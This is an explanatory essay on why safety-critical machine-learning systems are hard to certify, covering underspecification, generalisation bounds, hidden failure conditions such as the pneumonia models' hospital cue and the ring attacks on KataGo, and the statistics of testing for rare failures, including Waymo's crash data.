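| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Every copy did worse on the damaged images, which is a problem of robustness. The spread between the copies' scores shows underspecification. For ResNet-50, this spread was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on standard ones. A copy's score on standard images also did not reliably predict its score on damaged ones. The spread was much smaller for changes in brightness, so training seems to determine some behaviours better than others.

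Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16 percent of the standard images on average and 51 percent of the ObjectNet images. Some of that increase is expected, because models that make more errors have more chances to make different ones.

In the second case, which was closer to an approval decision, the researchers trained ten versions of a network to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, varying only the random starting values in the final stage of training. They measured performance as the chance that a version scores a diseased eye above a healthy one. Performance varied more between versions on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set (one-sided p = 0.007), though there were only 287 images from the new camera, against 3,712 in the standard set. Two versions had nearly identical calibration (agreement between stated confidence and actual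 results) on all four familiar cameras, but clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital that tested both only on the familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer either.

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) formally measure underspecification as the share of a model class taken up by the largest group of models that all have low error on the available data but give different answers on data from elsewhere. Taken literally, this definition is too strict, because it requires every pair in the group to disagree almost always, and with yes-or-no answers at least two of any three models must agree on each input. Their experiments are more useful. By penalising models for relying on the same features, they obtained three that answered most questions about a set of images identically but used different parts of the pictures, a difference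 that an ordinary test score would not reveal.

### Disagreement at equal accuracy

Equally accurate models can also disagree on ordinary test cases. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained the language model RoBERTa-large on each of 13 tasks with five different seeds. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, average accuracy was 85 percent and barely changed with the seed, yet two models gave different answers to about 5 percent of the questions. In deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, accuracy was 68 percent and two models disagreed on 21 percent of cases. If the models had made their errors independently, they would have disagreed on about 25 and 43 percent of cases, so they shared many mistakes.

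Other properties can vary much more than accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, again varying only the seed. Accuracy averaged 99.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. They also used a program to try to prove that no change to an image below a set size could alter the network's answer. At the size where the networks differed most, the program found a proof for 54 percent of images on average, with a standard deviation of 29 points between networks. They tested only 100 images. The program also had a five-minute limit, so a missing proof doesn't show that a network is fragile. Even so, engineers who had proved one network robust could not assume that a retrained copy was robust too.

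Retraining a model with a different random seed may affect its accuracy less than test scores suggest. Le and Cao cite work by Jordan (2023) in which seeds that did well on one test set did no better on average on a second one. Much of the difference in score between seeds is therefore luck in the choice of test cases. Even if their overall error rates are similar, the retrained models can still make errors on different cases.

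Language models from different companies disagree more. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and found that models with similar accuracy disagreed on 16 to 66 percent of them. Among models that scored above 60 percent, the range was 16 to 38 percent. Some of the models are now about two years old. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which compares the scores that language models give to texts, found that newer models disagree less but that a substantial gap remains.

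Such disagreements can change results that people rely on. Yang and Wang had eight language models mark pupils' essays from a trial of a reading programme. The programme's estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, depending on the model, compared with 0.44 using the original human markers' scores.

The models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance, and that more accurate models shared more of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) puts the rate of shared wrong answers at 87 percent on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of those questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, though giving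 weak models an equal vote probably also lowered the result. Disagreement between models proves that at least one of them is wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

Equally good models can also agree on most predictions. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 points-based scoring systems to predict whether people leaving Catalan prisons would return. A random pair of these systems agreed on about 91 percent of people, and nearly 70 percent of people got the same prediction from all 78. Most disagreements concerned people close to the cut-off score. With 78 systems that are each wrong for about a third of people, a random pair could agree as little as 55 percent of the time.

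Singh and Castillo suggest that their constraints may have helped. For example, no system could lower someone's risk score because of an additional adverse factor. This fits the certificate argument, in which a narrower class contains fewer rivals. But these were simple systems with 43 inputs, and we should not expect a large network to behave as neatly.

Researchers call conflicting predictions from equally accurate models "predictive multiplicity". *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes measuring it for each person affected by a system covered by the European Union's AI law. It argues that if equally accurate models give conflicting predictions for someone, none of them can make a reliable prediction about that person. Such conflicts seem a sensible warning sign, although they won't reveal errors that all the models share.

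### What a generalisation bound guarantees

Statisticians have a way to account for all the rivals in a class at once. A generalisation bound is a proved limit on how far a model's error on new data can differ from its error on the data already seen. Leaving out small constants, which vary between textbooks, the classical bound on this gap is

√((*d* log(2*n*/*d*) + log(1/δ)) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of training examples and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. It applies to every function in the class, whichever one training selects.

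The number *d* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of yes and no answers. If an alarm program can only leave conditions out, *d* is 3, because keeping or dropping each condition determines the answer to a different one of the three tests described earlier. If the program can be any function of three inputs, *d* is 8. In neural networks *d* generally rises with the number of parameters, but the one-parameter function that can fit any dataset has an infinite *d*.

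Suppose *d* is one million, which is modest for a modern network, and engineers have a million training examples. With δ = 0.05, the second term is negligible and the bound is √(log 2), or about 0.83. A model with no training errors could still be wrong on 83 percent of new cases, which makes the guarantee nearly useless. A weak guarantee is expected here, because the class could have fitted some set of a million inputs whatever their labels were. Engineers would need about 120 billion examples to bring the gap down to 0.01.

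The classical generalisation bound is loose because it covers models that training would never produce. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that such bounds often guarantee nothing for large networks. A bound from an independent test set avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the number of parameters. But Europe's aviation regulator also asks for generalisation bounds, so tighter ones would be valuable.

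Modern bounds replace *d* with the length of a description of the trained model. If a code fixed in advance can describe the model in *L* bits, the gap in error rate is at most

√((*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

There are at most 2ᴸ descriptions of *L* bits, so when *L* is small, few functions could have fitted the data by luck. This makes it possible to bound the gap between a model's error rate on its training examples and its error rate on new data from the same source. With a million examples, the bound for a model with a million parameters stored at 32 bits each is 3.3, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the same model compresses to 10,000 bits, the bound falls to 0.06. For a bound of 0.01, the model would have to compress to about 284 bits, or 36 bytes.

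According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy obtained an informative generalization bound in 2017 for a three-layer network that read handwritten digits. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) credits Lotfi and colleagues with the first such bound for large language models, in 2024.

Qiu and colleagues have since obtained the tightest bounds for language models with billions of parameters. In their method, a "student" model generates possible training data, and a "teacher" model, which learns from real data, selects what the student trains on. Anyone with the student's starting point and a record of those selections can rebuild the trained student exactly, so the record fully describes it. The record is short because each selection takes few bits to record when the two models' predictions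 are already similar. For models trained on about 20 words or word pieces per parameter, the record comes to roughly one bit per parameter, and the bound gets tighter as the models grow.

The guarantee is still fairly weak. At one bit per parameter and with a vocabulary of about 50,000 word pieces, Qiu and colleagues' formula allows perplexity on new text to be roughly twice that on the training text, or somewhat more. The guarantee also applies to the student, not the teacher. Similarly, a bound that engineers prove for a compressed copy of a model may not hold for the original.

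All these bounds limit average error on new data from the same source as the training data. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same error on such data, so an engineer could not have used a tight bound on that error to work out which copies would be most accurate on pixelated images.

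## Conditions of failure: why developers cannot list them

A bound on average error limits how often a model will fail, but it doesn't tell engineers when. Let X be the set of inputs a model h may meet in use. The failure set is

F = {x in X : h(x) breaches the requirement}

The failure rate is P(F), the probability that an input met in use belongs to F, the set of inputs on which the model fails. Engineers can estimate P(F) by picking inputs at random and counting the errors, without knowing what the errors have in common. To describe F, they need a rule that sorts inputs into safe and unsafe before the model runs. A condition of failure, such as low sun ahead of the camera, is one part of such a description.

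Suppose two aircraft detectors each miss one aircraft in a thousand, and only when the sun is low ahead. The first detector's developers know this, so they can forbid its use in those conditions or add a radar. Nobody has noticed the weakness in the second, so a pilot flying towards a sunset will get no warning of other aircraft in image after image.

A condition of failure is a circumstance in which a model fails, such as low sun for the detector. It differs from the FAA's "failure condition", which is an effect on the aircraft or on people, such as a collision after a missed detection.

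### Three obstacles

One obstacle is the number of possible inputs. There are about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 levels of brightness. Most of them look like static, but engineers can't restrict the search to realistic images because nobody has an exact definition of "realistic".

When a model has few inputs, engineers can list every failure. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* does this for simplified collision-avoidance systems, whose inputs are a handful of numbers such as the distance and bearing of the other aircraft. Researchers divided those numbers into a grid, ran a neural network on every grid point, and compared its output with a table of correct answers. The best designs got at least 97 percent right. The researchers stored the remaining cases in a small lookup table, which overrides the network in those cases. This guarantees correct output only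 at the grid points, and it requires a table of correct answers, which does not exist for photographs.

Another obstacle is that engineers describe conditions in terms like fog, glare or age, while an image model computes with pixels. A detector might fail whenever a certain weighted sum of 4,096 pixel values is greater than 7. This rule would describe F exactly, and a computer could check it instantly. But the sum would be above 7 for some foggy images and below it for others, and the same would be true of clear images. The rule would be useless in a flight manual, and testers who sorted the errors by weather would probably conclude that they were random.

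Finally, developers don't know all the conditions of use in advance. A team that built a pedestrian detector before electric scooters became common would have had no reason to collect pictures of people standing upright and moving at the speed of a bicycle. Nolte and colleagues rightly point out that this uncertainty comes from the open world and affects hand-written software too. But once someone thinks of scooters, a programmer can read a hand-written rule and work out what it will do with them, whereas a team with a trained model has to collect pictures and test it.

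### How a model fails inside its declared domain

Developers deal with unknown conditions partly by declaring an operational design domain, the range of operating conditions for which they designed the system. In its guidance, the *Concept Paper*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for a set of operating parameters, the range and distribution of each, and any dependencies between them. An input outside the range of at least one parameter is an outlier. An edge case has a rare value for one parameter, and a corner case has rare values for two or more.

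Take an aircraft detector with three declared parameters:

- average brightness between 60 and 200, on a scale from 0 to 255
- blur of at most two pixels
- clear, overcast or lightly rainy weather

Now a white glider passes in front of a bright cloud. The image has an average brightness of 170 and a blur of one pixel, and the weather is overcast. The image is well inside the domain and is not an edge case, but the model misses the glider because its pixels are almost the same shade as the cloud's. Average brightness is calculated over the whole image, so it does not measure the contrast between the aircraft and its background.

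EASA calls an input like this a "novelty" if it is inside the declared domain but would have been outside it if the developers had included another parameter. Here the missing parameter is contrast. Adding it would help testers, who know where the glider is in each test image. It would help much less in flight, because the system can measure brightness and blur directly but has to find an aircraft before it can measure that aircraft's contrast. Excluding low contrast from the domain would also remove the requirement to detect the aircraft that pilots are most likely to miss.

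Developers also cannot keep adding parameters until the domain describes everything. If they divide each parameter into ten ranges, three parameters give 1,000 combinations and ten give ten billion, most of which would have no test images.

### Where failures come from

The most familiar source of failure is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. For example, D'Amour and colleagues tested the retinal models on images from an unfamiliar camera.

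A model may also rely on an accidental cue, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't what the model is supposed to detect. If most training pictures of aircraft include a vapour trail, a detector may learn to find trails instead of aircraft. It will still do well in testing as long as the test pictures come from the same collection.

Sometimes the failures are concentrated in a subgroup that the average hides. If a model is right on 98 percent of cases in a common group and 60 percent in a group that makes up 5 percent of all cases, its overall accuracy is still 96.1 percent. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which skin-lesion classifiers did consistently worse on melanoma, the rare and dangerous class, and noticeably worse on darker skin, which was underrepresented in the training data.

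An opponent can also cause failures by searching for inputs in F. P(F) is then a poor guide to danger, because it is based on how often those inputs occur in ordinary use. An opponent who finds a single one may be able to present it every time.

These sources overlap. An accidental cue often does no visible harm until the distribution shifts, as happened with chest X-rays.

### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

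In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a diseased case above a healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

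They trained one network on pooled images from NIH and Mount Sinai. On new images from the same two sources, its AUC was 0.931, but on images from Indiana it was 0.815. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. A model can score higher on the pool than on either source alone if it is good at telling the sources apart.

That would have helped here, because pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2 percent of the NIH images. Mount Sinai supplied about 91 percent of the pool's pneumonia cases and 20 percent of the images without pneumonia. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital reached an AUC of 0.861.

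To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5 percent of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied from set to set.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
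| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model scored on the hospitals it was trained on, but its score on Indiana data did not improve. When the diagnosis was equally common at each training hospital, the two scores were nearly equal.

A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It partly used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but covering the token would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the source with at least 95 percent certainty from each of about 36 regions, on average. Small differences in scanning or image processing may have been enough to reveal the source, and an engineer would struggle to list such differences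 as failure conditions.

Training and testing at a single hospital might not solve the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished emergency-department X-rays from ward X-rays with no errors in 6,254 images, and the two groups had different rates of pneumonia. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored one kind of image with its colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

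The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of those patients had pneumonia, and the 95 percent interval for the pooled model runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The pooled model was not clearly worse in Indiana than models trained on one hospital, which scored 0.725 and 0.756 there. The cue mainly inflated the pooled model's score at the hospitals it was trained on, so another hospital that relied on that score would have expected the model to perform better than it did.

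Zech and colleagues also describe how tests at other hospitals might not reveal a model's reliance on a misleading cue. X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the chest tube used to treat it. A model that learned to find tubes could do well in tests at every hospital but miss collapsed lungs in patients arriving at an emergency department, who don't have a tube yet.

Similar cues appeared in chest x-ray data during the pandemic. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, an Italian study from 2021, notes that most published COVID-19 detectors used a collection of x-rays from children aged one to five as their images of patients without COVID. A network could tell these children from adult COVID patients by ribcage size. The study warns that such differences may have inflated the published scores.

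### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a simple strategy

In the board game Go, players place stones and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it uses a neural network to search ahead, and engineers measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines. Even with far fewer visits than it normally uses, it plays better than any human.

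In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It couldn't read KataGo's parameters, but it could run the network on any position to predict KataGo's reply.

The first attacker played against a version of KataGo that did not use search, and won by tricking it into passing while behind on points, which ended the game. The researchers blocked the trick with a rule against early passing and trained a second attacker, which found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring, which KataGo did not defend in time.

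This attacker was trained with less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman level of search. Even when KataGo used ten million visits per move, it lost 72 percent of the time. Human amateurs beat the attacker easily, because it plays Go badly and wins only by exploiting this one blind spot. Human experts learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help, and it also worked against other Go programs.

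Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody expected KataGo to play perfectly in all of them. But after millions of games of self-play, it still made a mistake that an amateur can see. The ring positions probably almost never arose in those games.

Unlike the X-ray cue, this condition of failure can be described in terms people understand, which should make it easy to fix. KataGo's developer began trying in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

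The repaired program never lost to the original attacker. But after the researchers trained that attacker further against it, using 8 percent as much computing as the defence had used, the attacker won 92 percent of games. More search helped to some extent. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that a new ring attack won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits, and 27 percent at 65,536. The developer then added positions from the new attacks to the training. Another attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56 percent of games at 65,536 visits.

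For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program beat all eight attackers it had trained against. The ninth attacker still won 42 percent of games against it at 65,536 visits, and a new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing used to train the defender, won 81 percent at 512 visits. The third repair replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer. It also lost to ring attacks, so the original design was not the cause. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore such positions.

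Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, confirmed that even some that looked different were ring attacks. The variants are about equally easy for a person to defend against, but a slightly different group of stones inside the ring could be a new problem for the program. The repaired programs handle some rings and not others, so "rings" is a good name for the weakness but doesn't specify which positions make the programs fail.

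Most aircraft cameras don't face an opponent, so these win rates can't be converted into accident rates. But they are strong evidence that a system with excellent average performance can still have gross failures.

A later experiment on a very different task followed the same pattern. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used an automated attacker against a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut successful attacks at its weakest point by 96 percent, from 36,610 to 1,339. A new attacker then found a weak point that the first had not exploited.

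### Searching for failures

The Go attackers also show that engineers can discover conditions of failure automatically. For models without an opponent, the usual target is a weak subgroup, which researchers call an error slice. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines one as a group S in which the average loss exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen margin ε:

E[loss | S] > E[loss] + ε

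The group should also be coherent enough for a person to interpret. Without that condition, the set of all the model's errors would qualify, and finding it would not help.

If each example comes with recorded properties, such as age or time of day, a program can search combinations of them for the groups on which a model performs worst. Images usually lack such records, so many methods group images that a network represents in similar ways, then rely on a person or a language model to work out what each group has in common. Konforti and colleagues object that a description written by a separate model may have little to do with why the network failed.

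Their alternative works on models that first predict human concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then predict a diagnosis from those concepts alone. The method finds the concepts that most affect the diagnosis in wrong cases, groups the errors by their scores on those concepts, and labels each group with the concepts that define it. They report that it recovers known biases better than earlier methods. This is a natural test, but it doesn't show how many unknown biases the method would find. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) likewise searches along properties that people choose beforehand. This makes the results readable, but a weakness outside the chosen properties will probably go unnamed.

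*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) measured how often one such search misses a real weakness. The search compares a language model's error rates on questions with and without each listed property. It then shuffles the properties among the questions to see how large a difference chance can produce, and checks any larger differences on separate questions. The search confirmed an obvious weakness in a test of 160 questions about linked tables, where the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong on 65 percent of questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5 percent of the others. It confirmed no weaknesses on samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public tests.

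To find out how often the search would miss a real weakness, the researchers planted a single one in simulated data of the same sizes. When the weak group's error rate was 5 to 15 percentage points higher, the search confirmed the weakness in only 0.4 to 9.7 percent of simulations. It confirmed the weakness about 80 percent of the time only when the gap was 36 to 47 points. The search also reported at least one pattern in 2.6 to 8.5 percent of simulations that contained none.

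These samples were small, and larger ones would work better. By the standard formula, testers need about 390 examples in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in errors from 40 to 50 percent, if they examine only that property. Safety work usually involves rarer conditions and rarer errors. Suppose a condition occurs in one image in a thousand, and the model fails in 10 percent of those images but only 0.1 percent of the rest. A test of 10,000 images would include about ten with the condition. The model would fail on about one of those and about ten of the others. Nobody would notice a pattern in these errors, although the model fails a hundred times as often in that condition.

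Simulation can supply more of the rare cases. Engineers describe a scenario with adjustable settings, such as a pedestrian's speed and the height of the sun, and score each run by how close the car came to hitting someone. A search program then changes the settings to make the score worse, but it may keep returning versions of the same crash. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID, which searches for settings in which game-playing programs fail and is designed to keep a varied collection of them. MADRID needs no training of its own and works with any type of program.

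A failure found in simulation gives developers something to investigate, but a search that finds none is weaker evidence. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a US National Science Foundation workshop report, notes that testing and simulation give no formal guarantees, lack adequate measures of coverage, and may not match the settings in which people use the system. A simulator also contains only the conditions its makers thought to include, so it would not have included electric scooters until someone modelled them.

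Engineers could instead use data to define the operating domain, by training a second model to recognise inputs like those on which the first did well and switching the first off for all other inputs. The second model might detect images from a new camera or in unfamiliar weather. It is less likely to flag the X-ray of a patient with a collapsed lung and no chest tube, which may look ordinary, and it also has its own failure set.

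EASA's approach to novelties is slower, since it lets developers revise the declared domain after analysing each one. Nolte and colleagues similarly want manufacturers to monitor vehicles in the field, reassess the risk when an assumption proves wrong, and ground the fleet in severe cases. Monitoring can find conditions that nobody imagined during development, but only after a vehicle has encountered them on the road.

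## Accuracy: what a test score can guarantee

Accuracy is the share of a stated set of cases that a model gets right. If those cases are a large random sample of the ones the model will handle in use, engineers can use the score to bound the model's true error rate. They can get a much tighter bound this way than from a complexity-based one, provided they test only the model they plan to use, on examples kept out of training.

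### Fifteen thousand random examples

Let *p* be the model's true error rate, the probability that it is wrong on an input it receives in use. Training is over, so *p* is fixed. However many parameters the model has, testing it on a randomly chosen input is like tossing a coin that comes up "wrong" with probability *p*.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of many independent tosses is likely to be from the truth. If engineers test *n* examples and measure an error rate of *q*, then

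P(*p* ≥ *q* + *t*) ≤ exp(−2*nt*²)

The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95 percent confidence, and solving for *n* gives *n* = ln(20) / (2*t*²). For a margin *t* of one percentage point, that is 2.996 / 0.0002, or 14,979 examples. So if a model gets 2 percent of 15,000 random examples wrong, engineers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below 3 percent. The classical complexity bound needed about 120 billion examples for the same margin.

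Halving the margin *t* quadruples the number of examples *n*, and a margin of 0.1 percentage points takes 1.5 million examples. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, an error rate near 50 percent, where chance variation is greatest. When errors are rarer, an exact calculation needs less data. If the measured error rate is 2 percent, fewer than 1,000 examples are enough to put the upper limit on the true error rate at 3 percent.

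### What the guarantee assumes

The test examples must be drawn at random from the conditions of use. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) define a network's error as the probability that it gets an input wrong, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in operation. They point out that this equals the "probability of failure on demand" in the industrial standard IEC 61508.

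A model's error rate therefore depends on the conditions in which it is used. Suppose an aircraft detector is wrong on 1 percent of daylight images and 20 percent of images taken at dusk. If 5 percent of the test images show dusk, the measured error rate will be about 2 percent. An airline that does 30 percent of its flying at dusk will see an error rate of 6.7 percent with the same model.

The draws must also be independent. A camera can record 15,000 frames in under an hour, but if the frames come from ten flights, the weather and the other aircraft hardly change within each flight, so the model's errors will hardly change either. Such a sample may provide little more information than ten independent draws.

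The test labels must also be correct. If people mislabel 1 percent of the test images, the measured error rate can be off by one percentage point in either direction, which is as large as the margin in the example above. Bensalem and colleagues note that sometimes no label is clearly right, because two people classify the same image differently.

Finally, the model must stay frozen, and engineers must not use the test set to choose it. Suppose a team has 1,000 models that are each wrong on 5 percent of inputs, and their errors are unrelated. On a test of 1,000 images, the best of them will probably show an error rate of about 3 percent by luck. Engineers can allow for this if they fix the list of models in advance. A one-point margin that holds for all 1,000 models takes about 50,000 examples, instead of 15,000 for a single model. Engineers can't make the same simple correction if they keep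 adjusting a model after seeing its score, because each new version depends on the test set.

### Failures too rare to measure

A margin of error of one percentage point is too wide when the maximum allowed failure rate is one in a billion hours. The best possible test result is no failures. If the failure rate is *p*, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. A model that makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen images may still be wrong on 1 percent of all the images they were drawn from. A single failure in the test raises the upper confidence limit to about 4.7/*n*.

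For a rate of one failure per billion hours, the rule requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years.

Two papers from 1993 made this argument about ordinary software. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. If the system processes ten inputs a second, that failure rate allows only about three failures per 10¹⁵ inputs. By comparison, an image model that is 99 percent accurate makes 360 errors an hour at that speed.

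Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what somebody with no other knowledge should believe after a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it survives another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. To claim an even chance that it will run for another billion hours without failing, engineers must already have seen it do so for a billion. They can claim more only if they had strong reasons for confidence before the test began.

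Both papers discuss ways around the problem, including testing faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second and the system receives only one input a day in service, the expected wait for a failure drops to 1.3 years. This approach might suit a model that doctors consult occasionally, though it would still take more than 400 million test cases, each with a correct answer. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubt is whether the simulated test and the method of judging each output can be trusted. For image models, that method is usually human labelling, which is slow and error-prone.

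Multiplying two models' failure rates underestimates how often both will fail together, because it assumes their failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini explained that this assumption fails even when separate teams build the two versions, since some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each model independently fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each model then fails on one input in 1,000. Multiplying those rates gives one joint failure in a million inputs, but the actual rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

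A good record with earlier products doesn't help much either. If a developer starts out knowing nothing about how reliable a method is, and it then succeeds ten times out of ten, the developer should still expect a one-in-twelve chance that the next product misses its target.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that their 1993 argument set no fixed limit on how low a failure rate engineers can show, although people often cite it as proof that nobody can show a rate below one in 10,000 or 100,000. They said the limit depends on the system and on how much testing engineers can do. This seems right, because a simple model with few inputs and a reliable way to check its answers could support a much stronger claim than a pedestrian detector. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to people using the argument to defend certification without any numbers.

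### Robotaxi mileage

Road vehicles have a less demanding target than airliners, because human drivers have many more accidents. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied the same zero-failure formula to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it is no worse. It would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent improvement.

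Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night, which would need 12.5 years to cover the smaller distance and about 500 to cover the larger. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, asked why the fleet should be limited to 100 cars. If each car drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, 100,000 cars would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The objection is fair, since a larger fleet would take less time, but it would still have to drive the same number of miles. Members of the public would also be on the road with the cars while the evidence was being collected.

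That is roughly what has happened. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers over the same distance in the same cities.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
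| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag opens | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The figures imply that Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while the human benchmark predicts about 58. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that American law requires and that other researchers can check. It also adjusted the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The least certain step is a correction for minor human crashes not reported to the police, which affects the figure for all injuries. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, so if any of those human crashes went unreported, its advantage there is larger than the figures show.

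Deaths are still hard to assess separately. At the 2013 national rate, 271 million miles of human driving would result in about three deaths, so a count of zero, one or two would be weak evidence. The national rate also includes motorways, which Waymo's benchmarks exclude.

The same data show how much a failure rate depends on where people use a system. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A car with two such crashes per million miles would be far safer than the average San Francisco driver but slightly more dangerous than the average Phoenix driver.

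### Do updates reset the count?

The RAND formula assumes that the system doesn't change. Strigini stated this assumption in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, and extended it to the way people use the system. Waymo, which reports its results by city, keeps developing the system that drove the 271 million miles. In July 2026, the company was preparing driverless service in four more cities and adapting its sixth-generation system to a new type of car.

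Strictly speaking, then, every update resets the count, because, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993, there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. The only direct evidence that a repair was harmless is a long period of running without a failure caused by it. Engineers can trace which functions a change to a hand-written program could affect, but retraining a neural network can change its answers on inputs unrelated to the reason for the update.

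Miles driven before a small update still provide some evidence about the updated car, but how much depends on how similar the two versions are. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity between software products. The mileage is therefore not enough by itself, and engineers need a separate argument that the update did not change the important behaviour.

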